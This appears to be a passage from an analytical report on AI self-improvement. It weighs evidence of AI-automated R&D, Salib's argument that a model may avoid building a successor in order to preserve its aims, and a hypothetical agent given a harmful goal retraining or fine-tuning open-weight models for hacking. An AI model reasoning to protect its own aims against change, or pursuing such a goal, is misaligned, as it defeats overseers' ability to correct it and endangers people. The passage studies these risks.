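Developers have far more chips and data than these academic teams, so signs of self-improvement might appear in their work first. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had made a piece of model-training code run about 52 times faster. Moonshot has claimed similar engineering ability for its open model, Kimi K3. According to Moonshot's report, which Clark describes in *Import AI 465*, Kimi K3 wrote a compiler, which turns programs into instructions for graphics chips, and it matched or beat established compilers on the supported tests. In a single 48-hour run, Kimi K3 also designed a chip for running a tiny model. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, notes that Moonshot didn't claim to have used any of this to train Kimi K3.

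The 52-fold speed-up applies to one program, and the number depends partly on how slow that program was to begin with. If a research project spends 20 per cent of its time running such code, making the code 52 times faster reduces the total time to 80.4 per cent of what it was, so the project goes only about 1.24 times as fast.

Anthropic reports similar figures for its own research. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution. The company has looked for a sustained doubling of its research pace and hasn't found one.

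The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. This calculation treats shares of work as shares of time, which they may not be, but it shows why automation can rise quickly for a while without much effect on the overall pace. The effect could grow quickly later, since by the same calculation research would go ten times as fast at 90 per cent.

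Judgement may be harder to automate than engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that an agent designing its own successor unsupervised might run the experiments competently and draw the wrong conclusions.

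### Might a model avoid making its successor?

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable model with different aims would threaten the original model's goal, just as it might threaten people's goals. Nobody knows how to guarantee that aims survive a training run, so a model that understood the risk might choose not to retrain itself. This challenges the usual assumption among people who worry about recursive self-improvement, which is that a model with almost any goal would improve itself if it could, because greater ability helps with nearly everything.

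ChaosGPT ran into a crude version of this problem in 2023, when its own helper agent wouldn't research weapons.

Salib argues that a model takes the same risk whether it modifies itself or builds a successor. He is answering the objection that a model that changes its own weights is still the same model and so is not at risk. If the new version has different aims, it will act to keep them rather than change back. The original might be able to predict the change and stop in time, but Salib doubts it could do so without being able to read aims directly from the weights.

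He said on the podcast of Lawfare, the legal publication behind the paper series, that his argument applies only if models become able to recognise the danger before they become able to improve themselves. A model that acquired these abilities in the opposite order might improve itself without noticing the danger.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, takes the traditional view that models able to improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like. Others point out that some improvements, such as renting faster chips or writing a better tool, carry little risk to a model's aims because they don't change its weights. A simple goal may also be easier to preserve than a complicated one, and "do as much damage as possible" is fairly simple. Competition could also favor models that don't care what their successors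 want, since they would improve themselves while more cautious models held back.

Salib's argument is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement is automatic, but it gives little reassurance in this hypothetical. The agent's harmful goal comes from a person, and the harness sends it to the model as text. A retrained copy would receive the same text, so it would only need to be willing to follow the goal, without having it in its weights. The agent could also test the copy before switching to it, and the person who set the goal could order the training or do it without the agent. No experiment described here tests Salib's argument, because the agents in PostTrainBench were training small models of other kinds rather than their own successors.

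### A human team with the same weights

A well-funded team of specialists could download the same open-weight model and use every method an agent could, as well as agents themselves. At present the team would probably do better. The developers' own versions of the small models in PostTrainBench scored 51.1 per cent, compared with 39.0 for the best agent in the table. That comparison favours the developers, who typically use thousands of chip-hours, while the agents had ten. Nobody has tested a human team with the same ten hours, but a team with an unlimited budget wouldn't be held to that limit.

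OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, but its experts couldn't get it to match the closed model o3 at hacking or biology. An agent retraining gpt-oss on its own at the time is unlikely to have done better. However, the result is more than a year old, and newer open models give both people and agents a much stronger starting point.

Agents save the largest share of the total cost on small jobs. Ten hours of a specialist's time would cost $600 at $60 an hour, while Opus 4.5's run cost at most about $35, including the chip. On a $700 million training run, a hundred researchers would cost about $20 million for the 145 days, or 3 per cent of the total, assuming a salary of $500,000 a year each. A criminal using agents would also avoid the risk that a researcher gets suspicious and calls the police, though the company supplying the 100,000 chips might still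 do so.

Fine-tuning for a single purpose is therefore a more realistic danger than building a successor from scratch. A skilled team could try to transfer some of a larger open model's hacking ability to a small model that fits on a single hacked chip. Gao and colleagues did something similar with the skill of training models, but it is unknown whether this would work as well for attacks on defended networks.

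The cheapest way to gain general ability may be to wait for better open-weight models. UK AISI found in the summer of 2026 that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. A team or an agent that spent months preparing a training run and another 145 days completing it might find that a developer had since published an equally good model for free. If developers stopped publishing their strongest models, a private training run would give its owner abilities that no downloadable model had.
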